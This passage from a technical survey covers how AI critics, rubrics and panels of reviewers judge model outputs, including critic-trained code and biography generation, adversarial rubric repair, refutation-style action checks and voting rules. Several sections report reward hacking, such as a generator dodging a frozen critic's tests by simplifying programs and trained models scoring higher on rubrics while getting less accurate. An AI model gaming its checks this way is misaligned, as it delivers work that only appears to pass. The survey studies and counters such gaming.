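In the code experiments, training with the critic again gave slightly better results with much less checking. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on a set of programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training with the dataset's ready-made tests and 55.3 for training with a reward model. It used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Its 0.7-point lead over the ready-made tests is modest, and the ready-made tests did better on some of the benchmarks. *RLAC* does not report repeated runs for code, so some of the lead could be chance.

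### Frozen critics and random validators

*RLAC* also tests whether the critic needs to keep learning. In one code experiment, it freezes the critic while the generator continues to train. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. (*RLAC* calls this share the detection rate, but most papers call it precision.) The share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

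The generator's improvement can explain only part of the decline in errors found by the frozen critic, because the generator facing the trained critic ended up at least as good, and that critic still found errors. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on its earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

Training the critic had a small effect on the final programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the generator scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems.

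The biography experiments are harder to interpret. These used the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Setup | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random validator labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic gave slightly higher precision than the trained one, though the gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs. It did so by making the biographies less informative, with fewer correct facts than the untrained model's, whereas the trained critic's biographies had more. *RLAC* calls the frozen critic's score superficially high. That seems right for a biography, where readers want to learn something, but an editor who cares mainly about avoiding errors might prefer the frozen critic's version.

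This is a general weakness of scoring by the minimum. The easiest way to pass a search for false claims is to make fewer claims, and the rule gives no credit for adding true ones. The instruction to write eight sentences limits this but doesn't prevent it, because a sentence can be vague.

With random validator labels, the model ended slightly below its starting point. The method works because the validator filters out the critic's false findings, which are common even after the critic is trained. Late in training, the validator judged that about 60% of the facts the trained critic attacked were correct, compared with about 81% for the frozen critic.

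Some tasks have no validator as good as Wikipedia or a running program. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* reran the method on questions about people's feelings, intentions and preferences, using a frozen copy of the model as the validator. The table compares the method with training on a fixed rubric.

| Task | Untrained model | Fixed rubric | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
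| Intentions | 55.3 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| Sentiment | 64.9 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Humor | 63.1 | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| Preferences | 44.7 | 56.5 | 55.3 |

The critic was better on two tasks and worse on two, and on humor it left the model worse than before training. A weaker validator may explain this, but the tasks also differ greatly from biographies and code, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

### What rubrics do better

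A minimum can't rank two flawed outputs. An output that fails one criterion and an output that fails ten both get 0, even though the first may need a small correction and the second a complete rewrite. In *RLAC*, the generator is trained on pairs in which one answer passed and another failed, so it learns nothing from a task on which every answer fails. Such tasks become more common when the critic is asked for more findings per answer. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), counting the criteria that an answer passes produces many ties. A minimum produces even more because it has only two possible values.

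*PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint slides, ran into this problem with a rubric. Under the original rule, an output that failed any critical check scored zero, which often gave agents no credit for partial progress. The researchers replaced it with

score = max(0, critical − 0.3 × (1 − other))

where "critical" and "other" are the average scores on the critical and non-critical checks. An agent that passes three of four critical checks and half of the others now gets 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 instead of 0.

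Rubrics are also better suited to finding missing required content. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, one user asks about over-the-counter medicine for a friend who has eaten peanuts and has severe throat swelling. The rubric that Tkachenko and colleagues generated for this question has a criterion for advising immediate use of an epinephrine injector if one is available. An answer that only says to call an ambulance contains nothing false, so a critic told to find a false sentence, like the one for biographies in *RLAC*, would have nothing to report. Developers can tell a critic to look for omissions, but it must then identify the missing injector advice without a criterion that mentions it.

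Listing the required content helps only if the judge checks that it is there. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score on a criterion for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is absent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a judge used for training marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all disagreed. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left out or merely implied. The weaker of the study's two training judges made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

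Rubric scores are easier to compare than a critic's findings, because the judge applies the same criteria to each answer. A critic may test one program with an empty list and another with a negative number. If it finds a fault only in the first, the second may be better, or the critic may have missed an input that would have exposed a fault. A team comparing this month's model with last month's will usually want a fixed set of criteria.

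People can also inspect a rubric before anyone uses it. A doctor can object to a criterion, and a developer can see which criterion lowered an answer's score. People can check each of a critic's findings, but they have no list of what the critic examined but did not report. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compares a rubric to the specification of a measuring instrument, because changing the wording changes what the judge measures. If a rubric vaguely requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

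A drawback of a fixed list is that a model trained on it can improve on the listed criteria while getting worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a rubric, using a judge that agreed with stronger judges on about 92% of criteria. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but judges without it preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

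The judges without a rubric were also language models and may have disliked longer answers, but the reported decline in accuracy suggests more than a difference in taste. A better judge can't solve this problem, because the judge with the rubric was mostly right about the criteria it had.

### Using an adversary to improve the rubric

An adversary can look for gaps in the rubric before anyone uses it, rather than for flaws in a finished answer. It writes a bad answer that the rubric would pass, and the flaw in that answer becomes a new or stricter criterion. Two systems from October 2026 do this.

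In RubricArmor, a system by Yang and colleagues, a language model first writes a rubric from the question alone. An attacker then writes an answer that should pass every criterion but contains a serious defect. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect exists and makes the answer substantially worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds in a row bring no change.

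In the France example, the repaired rubric also checks where Paris is, so the answer that puts it in Asia loses a point.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and counted how often the better answer scored higher under the rubric. It did so 70.1% of the time with rubrics written directly from the question, 74.0% with the best competing method, and 77.1% with RubricArmor.

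Two simpler versions did much worse than the full system. In the first, the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and accuracy was 71.7%. This amounts to asking a model to criticize its own rubric, and on two of the nine sets it did worse than the unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that fixing imaginary gaps can make a rubric penalize good answers. In the second, the attacker wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect, and accuracy was 72.8%. The improvement seems to come from having a concrete bad answer and confirming that it is bad.

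The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7. Gains on that benchmark depended on which model wrote the rubrics, ranging from 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points across five models. The quality judge can also make mistakes, which then become part of the rubric.

Rubricon, Tkachenko and colleagues' system, uses a similar attack as one of several steps. It starts with the best of five draft rubrics and adds criteria from the other drafts and from the wording of the task. In a step called negative probing, a model writes deliberately weak answers whose flaws the rubric may miss. A reviewer who sees the task and the answer but not the rubric lists the defects, and another model turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into criteria. A further step does the same for omissions. It generates an answer meant to satisfy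 the whole rubric, and a reviewer looks for what is still missing.

Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight models with the generated rubrics and with rubrics written by experts, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both kinds of rubric put the answers in the same order.

| Stage | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
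| Best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria from drafts and task | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After looking for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing bad criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Negative probing gave the largest gain of any single step in the first round, and it helped on all four benchmarks. Adding criteria without an adversary did not improve the average. The final correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the strongest competing method and 0.402 for pooling all five drafts, which required 103 criteria. A correlation of 0.428 is still low, so these rubrics are far from a substitute for expert ones.

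The removal step also deals with a side effect of looking for flaws. Many of the resulting criteria are prohibitions, and as with the biographies, a standard made only of possible faults favors answers that say little. In the peanut example, one criterion was that the answer should not reassure the user that the friend can safely stay at home. The system removed this criterion because an evasive answer that says almost nothing would meet it.

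Both methods also improved training. In RubricArmor's tests, three small models trained on the repaired rubrics scored best on 13 of 15 measures. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Rubricon scored 0.739 on physicians' criteria for unseen HealthBench questions, compared with 0.708 when trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method.

Attacks can also show how much of a problem remains after a repair. Roy and colleagues had an attacker write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and a separate verifier decided whether each high-scoring answer was an exploit. After they edited the rubrics, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed. Agreement was also a poor guide to robustness, since the rubric-writing method with the highest agreement, out of six compared, was not the hardest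 to exploit.

A repaired rubric is also fixed once training starts, like the frozen critic whose tests the generator learned to avoid. The training results for RubricArmor and Rubricon show that fixed rubrics can still be useful, but a model that trains on them for longer may find gaps that the attacker missed. Developers could look for these gaps by repeating the attack and repair during training, using the model's own highest-scoring answers.

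## How a critic is told to look

When a critic has no fixed list to work through, its prompt determines which question it answers ("does this hold?" or "how could this be wrong?") and how much of the output it examines at a time.

Asking a model whether an output holds up can lead it to different evidence than asking what is wrong with the output, even though an output with nothing wrong with it holds up.

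### Looking for evidence against an action

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to "split last night's dinner bill among the attendees". The agent can confirm the bill amount and the guest list on the invitation and still miss that one guest canceled by message.

Suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation names three guests besides the user. The agent proposes to request $30 from each guest. A checker looking for support finds that the bill was $120, that the three names match the invitation, and that a quarter of $120 is $30. Every check passes, but one guest stayed home and still gets a request for $30. A checker looking for mistakes might realize that an invitation doesn't show who came. It would then search the user's messages, find the cancellation and have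 the agent request $40 from each of the two guests who ate.

Oh and colleagues built a method called BlackSwan around the second question. The agent can look up information freely, but before any action that changes something, such as sending a payment request, the model goes through three steps:

1. It states what the action should achieve. For the dinner, this might be that everyone who ate pays an equal share.
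2. It writes down up to five specific suspicions about how the action could go wrong, such as "someone on the invitation may not have come". Each suspicion must point to a particular part of the proposed code, such as the list of recipients.
3. It tests the suspicions by looking things up, without changing anything, and marks each one confirmed, dismissed or deferred. It defers a suspicion that no available evidence can settle, for example because the answer depends on running the action.

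One confirmed suspicion stops the action, and the agent is shown the evidence and drafts a new one. Deferred suspicions don't stop the action. After three redrafts, the agent runs its latest version even if a confirmed suspicion remains.

Only the second step is adversarial. Under the third step's prompt, the model must not defend the action, assume that a suspicion is true, or treat plausibility as evidence.

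The same model writes the action, identifies suspected flaws and tests whether they are real. The experiments therefore show the effect of changing the question a model answers, but leave open what a second model would add.

### Refutation and confirmation on AppWorld

In the main test, Oh and colleagues compared BlackSwan with an agent that has no checker and with ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met. ACCORD's code was not public, so they rebuilt it from its description. The test used AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps in which an agent does chores such as paying friends and managing alarms. The table shows results on the 417 harder tasks for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with its extended reasoning mode off.

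| Method | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 48.0% | $0.044 |
| ACCORD (confirmation) | 55.0% | $0.112 |
| BlackSwan (refutation) | 81.5% | $0.366 |

This comparison probably overstates BlackSwan's lead. Each agent's prompt included one worked example of a task. With three examples, ACCORD completed 69.3% of the tasks, while BlackSwan's results hardly changed with the number of examples. The gap is then about 12 points instead of 26.

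One task shows how the two checkers differ. A user wanted to turn off the alarms for meetings that coworkers had canceled by email. Both agents searched for "cancel meeting" and found two such emails. ACCORD's checker nearly repeated that search, using "cancel", found the same two emails and approved the work. BlackSwan checked whether anyone had canceled in other words. It searched for phrases such as "cannot make" and found a third email, with the subject "Skip this time?", that the agents' searches had missed.

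BlackSwan and ACCORD also differ in ways unrelated to the question. BlackSwan, for instance, has the model match the words of the task to the functions each app offers. In a further experiment that better isolates the question, Oh and colleagues varied whether the checker was asked how the action could be wrong or what it required to be right, and whether it wrote its points down before testing or formed them as it went along. The table gives the share of the harder tasks completed.

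| Question | Points written down first | Points formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must hold for this to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the critic for refutation instead of confirmation added 0.1 points without the written list, which is less than one task out of 417, and 5.6 points with it, or about 23 tasks. The list itself added 3.4 points when the critic was asked to confirm and 8.9 when it was asked to refute. BlackSwan's score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs in the main test, so the 3.4-point gain could be mostly chance, but the 8.9-point gain is probably real.

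Adding only "be skeptical" to a checker's prompt is therefore unlikely to help much. Oh and colleagues explain the result by comparing the list to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis before they collect data. A model that raises and tests concerns together tends to raise only those that look easy to settle. A fixed list also forces the model to give a verdict on every suspicion, so it can't skip an awkward one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

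Another possible explanation for BlackSwan's better results is that it does more work. On tasks that ended in failure, it made 0.91 new lookups per check, compared with 0.26 for ACCORD. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the checker never looked at the app where the mistake was, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's. But more reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. With extended reasoning on, ACCORD wrote about 10,500 tokens (word fragments) per task and completed 63.5% of the tasks, while BlackSwan with reasoning off wrote about 7,300 and completed 81.5%.

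### Rejections and costs

An agent's last action is to declare the task finished, so reviewing that action is the last chance to notice that something is missing. BlackSwan uses a different prompt for this review, which tells the critic to identify what part of the task is not done yet.

| Checker | Rejected the last action in failed tasks | Rejected the last action in successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
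| BlackSwan | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| ACCORD | 1.8% | 4.1% |

ACCORD's rejections were slightly more common in tasks that succeeded, so they gave no useful warning of failure. BlackSwan's rejections did give useful warning, but it still let the last action through without objection in about four out of five failed tasks. A justified rejection can lead the agent to fix the problem, and the task then counts as a success, so these figures are not quite detection and false-alarm rates.

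The default verdict may explain part of the difference. ACCORD's checker is instructed to approve an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct. ACCORD rejected 8.4% of all actions, and BlackSwan rejected 54.4%. BlackSwan's high rejection rate is tolerable here because the agent tries again, but it would be much less tolerable if a person had to read every objection.

BlackSwan costs about eight times as much per task as having no check, and about three times as much as ACCORD. It also completes many more tasks, so by the figures in the first table, each additional completed task costs about $0.96 with BlackSwan and $0.97 with ACCORD.

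BlackSwan helped less when the agent was already good. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% of the harder tasks without a check and 83.5% with BlackSwan. For the small model Qwen3-4B, BlackSwan raised completion from 12.2% to 27.6%, whereas ACCORD lowered it to 8.6%. Oh and colleagues did not test the strongest current models.

Looking for mistakes also can't settle what an ambiguous instruction means. If a request has two reasonable readings, BlackSwan may raise the same suspicion about one draft after another. Oh and colleagues suggest treating a recurring suspicion as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

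### Prompts that raise false alarms

In AppWorld, the model can look up the facts. When a model can only read the output, telling it to look for flaws may just make it flag more of everything, correct work as well as real flaws.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether 870 pieces of C and C++ code were safe. Half of the pieces had a security flaw. One prompt told the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and the other told it to "identify potential violations" of them. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the first prompt to the second.

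| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +29.7 | +25.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +26.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 | +7.6 |
| Average of all eight | +19.6 | +18.3 |

With the second prompt, models caught more flaws, but false alarms on sound code rose almost as much. For GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, false alarms rose more than detections, so these models became slightly worse at telling flawed code from sound code. Models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real vulnerability.

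The answer format limited explanations to ten words, too few to write out suspicions and test them. The experiment therefore resembles the version of BlackSwan without a written list, where the adversarial question barely changed the number of tasks completed.

Shahriar and colleagues also tried describing the consequences of a mistake. Warning the models that a missed flaw could cause a security breach barely changed the detection rate compared with a neutral prompt. Telling them that recognizing safe code prevents delays from false alarms lowered the detection rate by 25 points on average. A developer who adds such a sentence to reduce a critic's false alarms may also lose many real findings.

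A prompt can also raise false alarms by implying how many errors there are. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from student essays, each with three to seven known language errors. Changing "Does this text have errors?" to "This text has errors—find them" had little effect. The average number of reported errors rose by about 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and did not change significantly for the other four.

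Stating a number had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage had either two more or two fewer errors than it did. The GPT and Claude models changed their reported counts by 3.3 to 3.7 errors between the two prompts, nearly the full difference of four. Two Gemini models changed theirs by about 0.2. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when Yang asked neutrally. When Yang told it there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

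Critics should therefore not have a quota unless something else filters their findings. *RLAC* can give its critic a quota because it has a validator. BlackSwan's prompt has no quota; it sets a maximum of five suspicions, specifies that the number is not fixed, and allows an empty list.

Naming a single type of error can cause similar problems. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on reasoning that contained known errors. Judges given a prompt that listed a range of error types detected 48 percentage points more omissions than those given a generic prompt, with no increase in false alarms. Telling the judge specifically to look for omissions added another 11 points, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and the judge became worse at spotting contradictions and invented facts. Listing several kinds of error, as BlackSwan's prompt does, seems safer than emphasizing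 the one the developer is worried about.

### Doubts and counterexamples

The standard of evidence in the prompt also matters. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to develop 12 prompts for finding errors in competition proofs. Under the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", the model must assume that a proof is wrong and reject it over any doubt about any step. With this prompt, the open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. But the error-finding prompts also caused correct proofs to be rejected, in the worst case 37.3% of them.

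At the other extreme, a model given a prompt called "False Lemma Verifier" tries to disprove each stated lemma (an intermediate result) with a simple counterexample, and rejects the proof only if it finds one. Although a model can always find something to doubt, it can't produce a valid counterexample to a true statement, so this prompt produced very few false alarms. But it missed many errors, since a proof can fail without containing a false lemma.

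Another prompt, "Proof Repair", exploits a common weakness. Models checking a proof sometimes fill in a missing argument themselves and then accept the proof. This prompt tells the model to look for needed repairs and to reject the proof if it finds any.

For their final system, Naik and colleagues used a milder skeptical prompt alongside others. It tells the model to look for "*only* real flaws, not nitpicks" and to accept small gaps that a reader could easily fill.

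Even asking a model to explain its objections might make it reject more. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had models decide whether programs met their requirements. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict as well as give one, its rejections of supposedly correct programs on one benchmark rose from 184 to 451, while its acceptances of faulty ones fell from 19 to 0. This would be a problem for critics, because their job is to explain their objections.

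Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, found a much smaller effect, and audited the benchmarks. In the benchmark with 451 rejections, the released tests never ran their own checks, and the 533 pairs of programs covered only 91 different requirements, so a single wrong label could count against a model many times. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

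| Labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| After the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After correcting the disputed labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the apparent false alarms were therefore real bugs. Asking for an explanation and a fix still caused some extra false alarms, and it hardly changed how many bugs the models missed (1.0% with a verdict only, 0.8% with the longer answer). But it gave programmers useful repairs. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. For 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, Farrag estimates that the longer answer produces about two more false alarms and nine working repairs. That is probably a good trade for most programmers, but the programs were short, so the rates may be worse for large code changes.

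### How much to examine at a time

A critic can read a long output as a whole or one part at a time. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on judges of research agents, which search for information and write reports with sources. The researchers had a language model insert one error into a single step of the record of an agent's work or a single passage of its report, leaving the rest unchanged. Two people checked each altered version.

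A judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score than the altered version. The table shows how often this happened when judges scored with a rubric.

| Judge | Material | Judging the whole | Judging step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning steps | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Final reports | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning steps | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Final reports | 32.5% | 56.9% |
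| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning steps | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Final reports | 39.5% | 45.5% |

Judging smaller parts did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models with and without a rubric. A tie counts as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that the judges preferred the flawed versions. Qwen3-32B's 0.0% means that it never scored the original higher, but it may have given both versions the same score. One bad step in a long record may be too little to change an overall score.

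The experiment probably overstates the advantage of small parts. Each inserted error sits in one place by design, whereas a real agent's mistake may affect everything after it. The measure also doesn't count false alarms, so a judge that criticized every step could still succeed, as long as it criticized the altered step more.

The better choice also depended on the type of error. Step-by-step judging was better at catching evidence missing from a passage, poor expression, and steps where the agent made no progress. Judging the work as a whole was better at catching superficial reflection and drift from the user's question. A passage about the wrong topic can look fine on its own until the judge compares it with the request.

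Developers who split a long output should therefore also have a critic read it whole, or they may miss defects that span several parts, like those in the ordering agent's conversations.

Splitting can create false findings too. If a critic raises a false alarm on a share f of sound parts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound output with n parts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

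If a critic has a 5% false-alarm rate per part and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% for seven parts and 64% for 20. A critic that sees a part in isolation may also complain that something is missing when it appears elsewhere. Naik and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a step-by-step prompt for checking proofs, which made models reject many correct ones. The models may have stopped at a local inconsistency that the overall structure of the proof resolved. That prompt was also stricter than the others, so the step-by-step reading may not be the cause.

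One solution is to direct the critic to a part while letting it see the whole. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical proofs with a system called OSVerify. It searches the whole proof for errors, then each half, then each quarter, with the complete problem and proof included in every search. Most of the improvement in catching invalid proofs came by the time the system reached quarters. Short proofs often needed no further splitting, though long ones left more room for it. More searches also produce more false findings, so the system checks each finding before it rejects a proof.

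BlackSwan also checks both the small parts and the whole. Each ordinary check concerns one action, and the expected effect covers only what that action should do. Otherwise the checker could object to a correct first step because the second hadn't happened yet. When Oh and colleagues moved the method to a simulated online shop, where the agent chooses a product's size and color in separate steps, they had to explicitly instruct the checker not to block the choice of a size just because the color was still missing. The checker looks for missing options when the agent is about to buy.

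## Combining several reviews into one verdict

When a developer runs several reviews of the same output, some may contain objections and others may not. The developer then needs a rule for combining the reviews into one verdict, accept or reject. With the same five reviews of each output, a developer can catch most of the flawed outputs or very few, depending on the rule.

### Any objection, two objections or a majority

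Suppose n reviewers read each output independently. Each one objects to a flawed output with probability p and to a sound output with probability q. If a single objection is enough to reject, a flawed output gets through only when all n reviewers miss the flaw, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. False alarms add up as they do across the parts of a long output, so

detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

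If the rule requires at least k objections, the detection rate is the sum, for i from k to n, of

C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers out of n. Replacing p with q gives the false-alarm rate.

Suppose five reviewers each have p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, which is about how weak some current models are at checking proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 95% of the sound proofs but caught 32% of the flawed ones, where a catch counted only if the explanation was also right. The best model at catching flaws, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caught 55.8%.

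The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed.

| Rule | Flawed outputs rejected (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Any of five objects | 83 | 204 | 29% |
| At least two of five object | 47 | 20 | 70% |
| A majority of five objects | 16 | 1 | 94% |

Rejecting an output when any reviewer objects raises the detection rate from 30% to 83%, but also the false-alarm rate from 5% to 23%. With flaws this rare, most of the rejections are wrong. A majority vote almost never rejects a sound output, but it catches only about half as many flawed outputs as a single reviewer.

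On flawed outputs, a majority vote of these reviewers is less reliable than a single reviewer. Each reviewer is right 95% of the time about sound outputs but only 30% of the time about flawed ones, so a majority of 15 reviewers would catch only 5% of the flaws. Most work on panels of language models relies on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, as *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) notes. Under that theorem, a majority is more reliable than one voter if the voters are independent and right more often than not. These reviewers don't meet the second condition when the output is flawed.

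Under the any-objection rule, twenty reviewers would catch 99.9% of flawed outputs but also reject 64% of sound ones. Raising the number of reviewers and the number of required objections together works better. Twelve reviewers with a two-objection rule would catch 91% of flawed outputs and reject 12% of sound ones, which is better on both counts than five reviewers under the any-objection rule. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but real reviewers, especially copies of one model, often miss the same flaw.

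### What an objection or a silence is worth

The same 1,000 outputs can be sorted by how many of the five reviewers object.

| Objections | Flawed outputs | Sound outputs | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 696 | 2.4% |
| One | 36 | 183 | 16% |
| Two | 31 | 19 | 62% |
| Three or more | 16 | 1 | 94% |

An output that passes all five reviews is still flawed with a probability of about 2.4%, down from 10% before the reviews. If x is the share of outputs that are flawed to begin with, the share still flawed after n silent reviews is

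x(1 − p)ⁿ / [x(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Each review that reports no flaw multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 0.74 here. A better reviewer lowers the odds much more. If a reviewer catches 90% of flaws and has the same false-alarm rate, one review that reports no flaw lowers the probability of a flaw to 1.2%, which is lower than the probability after five such reviews from the weaker reviewers. The result also depends on the share of outputs that were flawed before review. If half were flawed, 18% of those that passed all five of the weaker reviews would be flawed.

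*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for deciding when a person has questioned a model enough to accept its claim. A running score starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the score is divided by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. The person rejects the claim if it fails any check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the probability of accepting a false claim at or below δ.

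For δ = 5%, the score must reach 20 for an output to be accepted. If the reviewer misses 70% of flaws, each review that reports no flaw multiplies the score by only 1.43, so acceptance takes nine such reviews. Running nine reviews would also reject 37% of sound outputs. If the reviewer misses only 10% of flaws, two reviews that report no flaw are enough.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) apply a much stricter test to mathematical proofs. Their system starts with 64 candidate proofs of a problem and has the model analyze each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best proofs, giving priority to analyses that report problems. It stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. Experts judged that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

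How strongly 64 reviews that find no flaws count as evidence against a particular flaw depends on how often the model notices it. A flaw that the model notices 5% of the time has only a 4% chance of being missed by 64 independent reviews, but one that it notices 1% of the time has a 53% chance. More reviews don't help with a flaw that the model never notices. False alarms also accumulate across reviews, so a sound proof would rarely pass all 64 unless the model almost never invented an error. Shao and colleagues trained their model partly to avoid false alarms, by rewarding it for reporting problems that exist.

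### Pessimistic verification

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the any-objection rule directly. Their method rejects a proof if any of several reviews finds a critical error. It has three variants:

- **Simple:** the model reviews the whole proof several times with the same prompt.
- **Vertical:** a program splits the proof into pieces of a few lines, and the model checks each piece once. It sees the whole proof each time but looks for errors only in its assigned piece.
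- **Progressive:** the model reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, as OSVerify does. The system drops a proof as soon as one level finds an error, so it spends the detailed checks only on proofs that have survived the coarse ones.

With three levels, the progressive variant makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

Dropping a proof early saves money without changing the verdict, because further reviews can't undo a rejection. The saving depends on how many outputs are flawed. In the 1,000-output example, stopping at the first objection would only cut the number of reviews from 5,000 to about 4,350, since most outputs are sound and need all five. Stopping early saves more on difficult problems, where most attempted proofs fail.

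The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of sound proofs accepted. On 300 proofs of olympiad problems that people had graded, GPT-5-mini had these results:

| | One review | Progressive, up to 7 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | about 68% | 84.2% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

Results were similar on the full set of 1,000 proofs, where balanced F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.833. The method also raised balanced F1 for almost every other model tested, on this benchmark and two others. Weaker models tended to gain the most, but they also wrongly rejected more sound proofs.

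Seven independent reviews with GPT-5-mini's single-review error rates would have caught practically every flawed proof and rejected 43% of the sound ones. The actual increases in flawed proofs caught and sound proofs rejected were both much smaller, partly because repeated reviews by one model tend to reach the same result.

Majority voting barely changed the results, however many reviews Huang and colleagues added. They explain that finding an error is a low-probability event, which a majority vote can't amplify. That is probably only part of the reason, because GPT-5-mini found errors in most flawed proofs on the first try. Differences in how hard the errors are to find could explain the rest. Suppose a model notices the error 95% of the time in the two-thirds of flawed proofs where it is easy to find, and 12% of the time in the third where it is hard. One review then catches 67% of flawed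 proofs. A majority of five catches nearly all of the easy errors and almost none of the hard ones, which is still 67% overall. Rejecting a proof if any of the five reviews objects catches 82%, because the model has five chances to find each hard error.

Splitting the proof mainly saves money.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One review | 0.78 | $0.006 |
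| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 reviews | 0.87 | $0.071 |
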